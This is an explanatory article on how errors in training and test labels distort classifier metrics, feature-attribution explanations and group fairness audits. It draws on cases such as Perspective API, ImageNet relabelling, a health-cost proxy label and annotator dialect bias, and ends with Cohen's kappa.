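# Labels treated as ground truth: how label error affects explanations of classifiers and fairness audits

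## What labels, explanations and fairness audits are

In supervised classification, a form of machine learning, a model learns to sort cases into classes from examples that already have answers, called labels. People write many of these labels, and instruments or other programs supply the rest. Practitioners usually treat labels as "ground truth", the standard for judging whether a model's output is right. But labels can be wrong, and a model trained on them can learn the errors. Label errors can then affect explanations of why the model decides as it does, and fairness audits, which compare the model's decisions or errors across groups of people.

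### A toxicity filter and its labels

Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", roughly rudeness that would drive people out of a discussion. The website picks a threshold and hides comments that score above it or sends them to a moderator. In 2021 the service handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw plans to close it on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it.

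Training, testing and auditing such a filter all rely on labels. In training, annotators label a large set of comments as toxic or not, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those labels. In testing, the developers run the model on labelled comments held back from training and count how often its outputs match the labels. In an audit, someone takes labelled comments that concern different groups of people and counts the mismatches for each group. All three procedures use the label as the correct answer without checking it. If the same annotators labelled the training and test comments, the test can count a mistake the model learned from them as a correct answer.

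That worry applies to Perspective in particular. Hartmann and colleagues note that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data, so a good result shows that Perspective follows the scheme but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Researchers also turned Perspective's scores into labels by cutting them at a threshold, often 0.7. They trained new classifiers on these labels and then evaluated those classifiers with Perspective.

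### Notation and measures

Y is the observed label, the class the dataset records for a case. Y* is the true label, the class the case would have if someone measured the concept of interest without error; it may be unknown or contested. Ŷ is the prediction, the class the trained model assigns. For the filter, 1 means toxic and 0 means not toxic.

A test compares Ŷ with Y, and a confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes. Here is one for 1,000 invented comments:

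| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Passed (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic (Y = 1) | 150 true positives | 50 false negatives | 200 |
| Labelled not toxic (Y = 0) | 30 false positives | 770 true negatives | 800 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts, and *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) sets them out in one place. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label, here 920 of 1,000, or 92%. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1), the share of comments labelled toxic that the filter flagged, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0), the share of comments labelled non-toxic that the filter flagged, here 30 of 800, or 3.75%. The positive predictive value, or precision, is P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1), the share of flagged comments that are labelled toxic, here 150 of 180, or 83%.

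Positive predictive value depends on how common the positive class is. If the same filter is used on a forum where only 2% of comments are toxic, and its true and false positive rates stay the same, its positive predictive value drops to 29% because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1.

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among all comments that score 0.8, about 80% carry the label 1, and likewise for every other value. Perspective's scores are not calibrated on real traffic, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 31% chance on a site where one comment in ten is toxic. The score would multiply the odds of toxicity by four in both cases, but on that site it would raise them from one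 to nine to four to nine.

All of these measures use Y. What they would be against Y* depends on two further quantities, the label error rates:

e1 = P(Y=0 | Y*=1), the share of truly positive cases that the dataset records as negative.

e0 = P(Y=1 | Y*=0), the share of truly negative cases that it records as positive.

Suppose 220 of the 1,000 comments are actually toxic. The annotators missed 44 of them, so e1 = 44/220 = 20%. They also marked 24 of the 780 harmless comments as toxic, so e0 = 24/780, about 3%. That leaves 176 + 24 = 200 comments with a toxic label, as in the table. In general, if π is the true share of positives, the recorded share is (1 − e1)π + e0(1 − π). Errors in the two directions can nearly cancel in the total even when many individual labels are wrong.

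On this dataset, a flawless filter, one with Ŷ = Y* for every comment, would flag all 220 toxic comments, but only 176 of them are labelled toxic. Measured against the labels, it has a true positive rate of 88%, a false positive rate of 5.5% and an accuracy of 93.2%. The ordinary filter in the table has a measured accuracy of 92%, so the flawless filter appears only slightly more accurate and appears to have a worse false positive rate.

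A dataset has label bias when e1 or e0 differs between groups of people. A related problem is the proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the one of interest, as when a dataset on reoffending records rearrests.

### Explanations by feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for one prediction. When the input is a comment, the features are usually its words. One family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature as a player and the prediction as the payout, with the features dividing the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*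 and showed that, within a class of additive attributions, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

Write v(S) for the model's output when it can see only the features in a set S, and n for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output moves when i arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. Suppose a filter scores the harmless comment "Gay pride" at 0.40. With both words masked it gives 0.10, with only "gay" visible 0.50, and with only "pride" visible 0.06. "Gay" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second, so its share is 0.37. "Pride" gets −0.07. The two add up to 0.30, the distance from the masked score to the actual one. The numbers are invented but the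 fault is real: in Jigsaw's own early tests, sentences like "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes another route. It makes many copies of the comment with random words deleted, asks the model to score each copy, and fits a simple linear model to those scores, with more weight on copies close to the original. The fit minimises

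Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²,

where f is the model under study, g the simple one, z an altered copy, z′ the list of words present in it, and π(z) its closeness to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps g readable, and the weights in g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation pointed to words such as "Posting", a piece of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

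Saliency maps are common for images. They colour each pixel by how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in that pixel. In a neural network, the gradient of the score gives this response.

All of these calculations describe f without using Y or Y*, so the labels affect them only through what f learned from them. An attribution can therefore be perfectly faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does, even when the model has learned from wrong labels. Plausibility is a separate property, the match between an explanation and what people would point to. It was low in the "Posting" example, which was useful because readers could tell from it that something was wrong with the data.

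### Fairness audits

A group fairness audit divides cases by a characteristic of the people concerned, computes the same measure for each group, and reports the difference, or disparity. Auditors disagree about which measure to equalise. The simplest is the share of each group that the model flags, P(Ŷ=1), which needs no labels. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Other audits compare positive predictive value or calibration. All these measures except the share flagged treat the label Y as correct.

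*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of this kind. It covered five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, and eight groups, using more than five million queries and four labelled datasets. The ToxiGen dataset contributed 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. When the team ran SHAP on the services' false positives, identity words such as "gay" and "jews" were among the largest contributors.

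The audit acknowledges that its group comparison assumes valid labels and groups whose comments are about equally hard to classify. It therefore includes a second test that depends less on either assumption. The team changed only the identity word in a sentence, replacing it with its majority counterpart, and compared the two scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. This shows that the word affects the score, but not how often the filter's decisions are wrong. Two of the researchers then read a sample of the supposed errors and sometimes agreed with the service rather than the dataset. Depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the codes they gave to false positives marked the comment as hateful, and 7% to 12% of the codes they gave to false negatives marked it as not hateful.

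### Where "ground truth" comes from

The term "ground truth" is older than machine learning. Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth, and traced its technical sense to military reconnaissance. A Central Intelligence Agency document of January 1964 uses the term without explanation, and another from February defines it in a footnote as finding out the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, had adopted the term by 1965. In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer complained that collection mistakes had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and suggested "surface observations" instead.

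In machine learning, "ground truth" no longer has to mean observations made on the ground. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil‑Fournier and Parikka, 2020) describes the newer meaning as the set of expected outputs, obtained by any means, against which a model's outputs are compared. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, likewise defines it as the labels that a project assumes to be correct. Such labels may not rest on better evidence than the model has. A surveyor who walks into a field sees the crop more closely than a satellite does, but an annotator who judges a comment usually has the same few lines of text as the filter.

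Woodhouse wants remote sensing to drop the term "ground truth", using an argument from measurement theory. A field measurement supplies an "accepted reference value", which people trust because its method seems less uncertain. He allows one exception for clear-cut classes, such as whether a field is wheat, which a person standing in it can tell. The boundary between forest and woodland is not clear-cut, because a classifier has to draw an arbitrary line through a continuous quantity.

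His best example against the term comes from Greenland, where scientists checked satellite readings of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, against weather stations on the ice. A station's sensor covers at most 346 square metres, and a satellite pixel about 214,000. A drone survey showed that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. Their instruments were accurate, but the patches they measured didn't represent that area. Because the station readings counted as ground truth, researchers had often blamed the discrepancy on the satellite. Testing a classifier against bad labels can similarly lead people to blame the model for errors in the labels.

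### The case that every ground truth is constructed

In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further than Woodhouse and make no exception for clear-cut classes. Someone has to decide where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, which classes exist, and who assigns them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to report these choices, build more than one ground truth where they can, and compare the results. In their view, reliability is "situated", meaning that a model is reliable in the setting its labels reflect, but perhaps not in others.

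Högberg and colleagues' clearest example is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. Its developers then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, trained a new classifier, and reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing the use. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter to them and how much accuracy they need. Merging classes also removes every confusion between them, so some improvement is to be expected whatever the quality of the labels, and the extra 18 points should not be read as evidence of better labels.

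The paper answers four objections. The first is that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. The paper replies that each step in making them had alternatives, and that ignoring those alternatives makes it harder to find better ones. The second is that experts can be trusted, either as oracles who are always right or as neutral sensors. But medical experts disagree with one another, and the same expert can read the same case differently on another day. Crowds of annotators vary as well. The third objection concerns adding more data, or more kinds of data, which the paper accepts might improve performance but would not remove the dependence on choices. The fourth is that documenting all this is too much work. The paper argues that the work is necessary if anyone is to use the labels properly.

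The reply about alternatives is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. People chose the five terrain classes, but once the definitions are fixed, the class a given patch of Mars belongs to is not a matter of choice. A label can then be wrong, and e1 and e0 have definite values even if nobody knows them. The argument is strongest where the definition is loose or where the people applying it cannot agree on what it covers.

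### Three assumptions in one term

People who call a set of labels ground truth assume that each case has a true label, that the recorded label measures it, and that errors are few and spread evenly across groups. These assumptions can fail separately, and each failure calls for a different remedy.

Whether a true label exists depends on the concept. A crater on Mars formed at a particular time, regardless of who looks at it. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, however, depends on whether a comment makes readers leave, and readers differ. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that fits poorly with this definition, in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there. Unless the definition specifies whose reaction counts, some comments have no Y*, and e1 and e0 have no meaning for them. Munir and colleagues argue that much disagreement between annotators is of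 this kind and that treating it as noise erases real differences of view. But disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no true label. Papenmeier and colleagues used a dataset of shoppers' wishes for either a laptop or a jacket, which includes the sentence "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The shopper presumably meant one of the two, so there is a true label, but no reader could recover it from the text.

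Sometimes a true label exists, but the recorded label measures something else. In a catalogue of fresh craters that Högberg and colleagues describe, a crater counted as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact. Some fresh craters were therefore probably labelled "not fresh", and more careful annotators could not have prevented this. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotators' instructions required only one of the two. If Y* follows the public definition, annotators who followed their instructions perfectly would never miss a toxic comment, so e1 would be zero. But they would also mark as toxic every rude comment that was unlikely to drive anyone away, so all the error would be in e0.

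A fairness audit depends most on the assumption that label errors are spread evenly across groups, and a low overall error rate does not guarantee this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments, or 2%, have the wrong label. Suppose also that 100 of the comments are in a minority dialect, 80 of those are harmless, and all 20 errors are harmless dialect comments marked as toxic. Then e0, the share of harmless comments marked as toxic, is 25% for that dialect and zero for all other comments. Similar errors may explain why Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. But Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked, so outsiders can measure the disparity but cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

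## How labels are made and where errors enter

A label results from a series of decisions: what concept to measure, what to record as evidence of it, who should annotate, what to tell them, and how to collect and combine their answers. Errors can enter at every step. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat this process as a form of measurement. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams often treat these decisions as defaults and leave them out of their papers, which makes it hard for later users of the labels to trace an error to its source.

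### Defining the concept

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for programs that sort scanned documents. Its makers took 400,000 pages from an archive of documents that US tobacco companies released through litigation, and divided them into 16 categories such as letter, memo and form. They warned that some of the archive's tags were missing or wrong and that the categories were not perfectly distinct, but they published no definitions. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write criteria for each category before counting errors. Some labels they count as wrong may have been defensible given what the people who tagged the archive meant by "letter" or "form".

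ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a different problem of definition. Researchers have used its 2012 version to compare image classifiers ever since. Each photograph has one label, typically the search term that retrieved it. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images of its validation set, which usually serves as the test set. A third of these images show objects from more than one class. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The label is correct, but the usual test would count the answer "desk" as a mistake. More careful annotators could not have prevented this, because the task allowed only one class per image.

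### Choosing what to record

Developers often skip annotation and take a proxy label from existing records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its training label was the amount spent on each patient's care.

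The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores as well as the patients' health records, so they could compare each score with the patient's later costs and health. The scores predicted costs about equally well for the two groups. In the top 5% of scores, average annual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

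The gap came from using cost as the label for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The cost records were accurate, so checking them against the bills would have found no errors, but they understated Black patients' need. If Y* is high need and Y is high cost, then e1, the rate of missed positives, was higher for Black patients than for White patients.

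To see how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same data, without race as an input, and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk:

| Training label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
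|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Black patients made up about 12% of the sample. Their share of the top group nearly doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions, while the values in the other columns changed by less than five percentage points. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three labels.

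A better-known figure from the study, a rise in the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that did not change the label. The team used the original program's scores and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures how large the gap was but does not estimate what a new label would achieve.

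The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often may receive fewer of them. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) uses hypertension records as an example of this kind of label error, since they can miss people in poor areas who have little access to care. If the same thing happened at this hospital, even 26.7% would be too low. At equal scores, Black patients were also sicker by measurements such as blood pressure, which rely less on a doctor's diagnosis.

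The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted cost and predicted health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A 2025 follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, reports that the AEquity method can identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patient records, 3% of the available data.

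### Preparing the cases and writing instructions

Before people can label data, someone has to decide what to show them. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had asked crowdworkers, people paid per small online task, to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Removing the page code would also remove bold type and font sizes, which affect clarity, but leaving it in would make the text hard to read.

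Another interviewee was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and had to choose how much text each label should cover. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt one another, so a claim can span several sentences. The team chose longer passages because it expected annotators to agree more often about them. This improved agreement, but a claim made three times in one passage now counted once. The labels therefore no longer measured how often the jury heard the stereotype, although the interviewee believed that repetition makes a claim more powerful.

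Instructions rarely cover every case in advance. Volkov and colleagues expected earlier studies of ImageNet's faults to be enough for writing reliable guidelines, but they had to revise them. Their first version told annotators to label every visible object. Some annotators zoomed in and found objects only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how closely each person looked. The revised version asked only for objects that stand out at first viewing. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team added separate tags for imitations and reflections, and later sent annotators back to images they had already finished.

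### Choosing the annotators

Annotators with the same instructions can still label a comment differently depending on what they know and believe, and this can cause label bias.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labelled "offensive" in the smaller set (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (correlation 0.35).

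Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set flagged as offensive 46% of the African American English tweets that were not labeled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in White-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on the African American English tweets, at 94% against 88%. The 46% and 94% figures are compatible only if at least 87% of the African American English tweets were labeled offensive, in which case a classifier could achieve high accuracy by flagging nearly all of them.

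The correlation alone does not show that the annotators were wrong. The makers of the smaller set found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, and African American speakers use some words of this kind among themselves without offence, so the search may have collected an unusual sample of the dialect. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of the relevant norms.

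In one experiment, three separate groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 1,351 tweets, with five answers per tweet from each group. The control group received no information about dialect or race. The second group saw each tweet's estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. The third group had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The control group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% for the dialect group and 30.1% for the race group.

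The wording of the tweets did not change, so the labels depended on what annotators assumed about the speaker. The lower figures may not be correct, though. Sap and colleagues point out that annotators may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators also described themselves as White, and annotators who speak the dialect might not have needed the extra information.

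Annotators can be biased in judging posts about a group as well as posts by its members, which Sap and colleagues studied. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 US adults to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The same people then labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. Each extra point in a group's perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group and about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with the other annotators. Perceived warmth had no significant association with either.

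Three per cent per point adds up to about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. The effect may be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately picked posts that trained annotators disagreed about. The finding is a correlation, and a third factor such as political outlook could influence both the ratings and the labels. Even so, if the posts are hateful, annotators miss more of the hate directed at groups they think less competent, and e1 is higher for those groups. The same paper reports that stereotypes about groups, measured from word associations in large collections of text, are associated with systematic errors by a trained hate speech classifier.

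One of these biases leads annotators to label some harmless comments by Black authors as toxic, and the other leads them to miss some hateful comments about a poorly regarded group. A single correction for "annotator bias", such as making all annotators more lenient, could therefore reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

Hiring experts helps with some tasks, but most of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees could not regularly afford them. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators themselves. All seven had a European background, and the team warns that these annotators may have missed cultural nuances of classes such as "abaya", a robe worn by some Muslim women. None was a wildlife expert, although ImageNet has many classes of similar-looking animals.

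### Collecting and combining the answers

Even well-chosen annotators with clear instructions make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a clerk who misclicks while entering whether a borrower repaid a loan. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed blamed most mistakes on tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from a few keywords instead of reading it. According to Munir and colleagues, workers in insecure jobs also sometimes give the answer they think the client wants, because they fear that an honest but unusual one will cost them money.

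Teams often collect several labels for each case and keep the majority's choice. This works well when annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator mislabels 20% of comments at random, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4% of comments and a majority of five on 5.8%. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share, such as when all five misread a dialect in the same way.

Merging also discards information. A vote of three to two and a vote of five to nothing produce the same label, and the published dataset may not include the vote counts. Three of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that some of their cases were truly ambiguous, but that they still needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

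### Five sources of bad labels

When a label looks wrong, the right repair depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources, for which the examples below come from several studies:

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator judges sentiment from keywords | Retrain, give feedback to or remove annotators |
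| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | Nobody has said whether a toy gun counts as a gun | Add a rule or a new category |
| Impossibility | The case contains too little information | A shopper wants "a new cheap one", and the text does not say of what | Supply more context or drop the case |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | A joke offends one reader and amuses another | State whose judgement counts, or change the categories |
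| Identity | The annotator is the wrong kind of annotator for the purpose | A language model fills in a survey of human preferences | Remove those annotators' labels |

If annotators disagree because the instructions lack a rule, retraining them will not help. More detailed instructions will not help either if the correct label depends on something annotators cannot know, such as what a shopper had in mind. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of managers who treated widespread disagreement as error, rejected large numbers of annotators' work and refused to pay for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, replacement annotators would have had the same trouble. Letting annotators mark a case as impossible to label is an easy way to distinguish such cases from those where the instructions are ambiguous.

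Some label errors can be corrected by finding where the image came from. ImageNet labelled one photograph of a snake "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Another vote among non-experts would have been little better than a guess. Volkov and colleagues instead searched for the image online, traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to "sidewinder".

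Ambiguity and subjectivity are harder to tell apart, and Harvey and colleagues recommend the same repairs for both. The two differ in what the new instructions must contain. A rule such as "Toy guns are not guns" settles an ambiguous case for everyone. For a subjective case, such as an offensive joke, the team has to choose whose reaction to measure, and people outside the team may reject that choice. Some cases also have more than one cause. A tweet in African American English may come without information about its author, and the instructions may not specify whose norms apply. The extra information in Sap and colleagues' experiment addressed both causes at once, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

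The problem with the cost label in Obermeyer and colleagues' study doesn't come from any of the five sources, because no annotator was involved and the records were accurate. The solution was to choose a different outcome to predict, since better annotation would not have helped.

### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports the first systematic count of label errors across ten popular datasets. The researchers used a method called confident learning to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged case, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of flagged cases was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

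| Dataset | Content | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images, 100 classes | 5.85% |
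| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average label error rate of 3.3% is a minimum, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. However, some of the counted errors are doubtful. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, 597 are images in which most workers saw both the recorded class and the algorithm's alternative. Those labels are incomplete, and excluding them lowers ImageNet's rate from 5.8% to 4.6%.

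Audits from 2026 found higher rates. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the labels on the same ImageNet images to be wrong. The labels had not changed since 2021, but this time annotators looked at every image. By the team's counts, the mislabeled images include 1,886 with no object from any of the 1,000 classes, 2,763 that show one class other than the recorded one, and 1,387 that show several classes but not the recorded one.

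The error rate changes with the way errors are counted. Leaving out the images that fit no class reduces it to 8.6%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses the same new annotations but keeps only 30,908 of the images, and reports 8.09%. Estimates of the share of images that need several labels vary even more. Earlier relabelling projects put it between 11% and 22%, Volkov and colleagues put it at 33%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, puts it at about 40%. An error rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule for what counts as an error and a description of the cases included.

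Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. The highest reported accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, a program that classified every page correctly would score about 89.5%. The leading programs must therefore be reproducing many of the wrong labels.

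Error rates are higher still in test sets made from images that earlier classifiers got wrong, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. A classifier can fail on an image because the image is hard or because its label is wrong, so selecting failures also selects label errors. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one annotator labelled 200 images from such a set without seeing the recorded labels. The annotator could decide on 143 of them, and 41% of those had a wrong label (95% confidence interval: 33% to 48%). The interval does not account for the annotator's own mistakes, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

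### Labels made by language models

Language models now produce many labels that people used to write, and for some tasks they do it better. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model outperforms crowdworkers who lack substantial training or expertise. Results are mixed when models are compared with trained annotators. On difficult ImageNet images where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, disagreed with the team's annotators, the annotators accepted or added the model's answer about half the time. They kept their own answer in the remaining cases, and Volkov and colleagues judge that the annotators were right in those. The team recommends combining model and human annotation.

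AI annotators don't get tired or bored, which removes a common cause of human error. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said that AI annotators made fewer errors than people but that the errors were often harder to explain. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the labels greatly. A researcher could exploit this by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the desired result, a practice that Baumann and colleagues (2025) call "LLM hacking".

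Errors in a model's labels are less likely to cancel out than errors made by several people. Different people tend to make different mistakes, so a majority vote removes many of them. Five answers from the same model are closer to five answers from one person. If the model misreads a dialect, it will probably do so throughout the dataset, and a majority vote will keep the mistake. The model's labels can therefore have a lower overall error rate than human labels but a higher one for a particular group.

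*Hard or Mislabeled?* reports uneven errors in a related task, in which models judged whether existing labels were correct. In one set of images, 32% of the labels were wrong, but the models called only 17% wrong. For every 100 images, they found about 13 of the 32 wrong labels and rejected 4 correct ones. Their error rates varied with the kind of image, so a correction based on photographs might not work for sketches.

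Many projects try to catch such errors by having people check the model's labels. Munir and colleagues found that this makes people more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of rejecting it. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which people adopted model labels they would not have chosen on their own. A high approval rate from human checkers is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. Even the new ImageNet labels are not fully independent of models, because annotators saw model predictions while labeling. Volkov and colleagues kept the predictions anonymous and optional, but acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced some decisions.

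Some labels come from language models without the dataset's makers knowing. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using them. A model may improve the answer to a factual question, but when the question is about how people feel, its answer doesn't come from the people whose views the project set out to record.

The risk is greatest when the model that produces the labels is related to the model being evaluated, as when researchers trained and evaluated classifiers on Perspective's scores. Volkov and colleagues warn that when a benchmark's labels come from the kind of model it evaluates, the benchmark may measure agreement with the labelling model instead of ability.

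## What agreement between annotators shows

When several annotators have labelled the same cases, teams usually judge the labels by how often the annotators agree. One reason, as Harvey and colleagues note, is that anyone with two labels per case can calculate agreement, whereas checking labels against the truth requires already having the truth. Many teams go further and treat the majority's choice as the true label.

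Annotators whose mistakes are unrelated seldom make the same one, so an answer that two of them share is more likely to be right than an answer only one of them gave. This reasoning fails, as majority voting does, when annotators share a mistake. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability (repeating a measurement gives the same result) from validity (the result is correct). Harvey and colleagues accept agreement as a sign of reliability but not of validity.

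### Cohen's kappa

Some agreement is luck. Two annotators who each flag half of all posts at random will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged cases at random but kept their own overall rate of flagging. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

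Suppose two annotators each flag 50 of 100 posts as toxic, and 48 of those posts are the same:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| A passes | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The annotators agree on 96 of 100 posts, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for flags plus 0.5 × 0.5 for passes, or 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.92, which most teams would call excellent.

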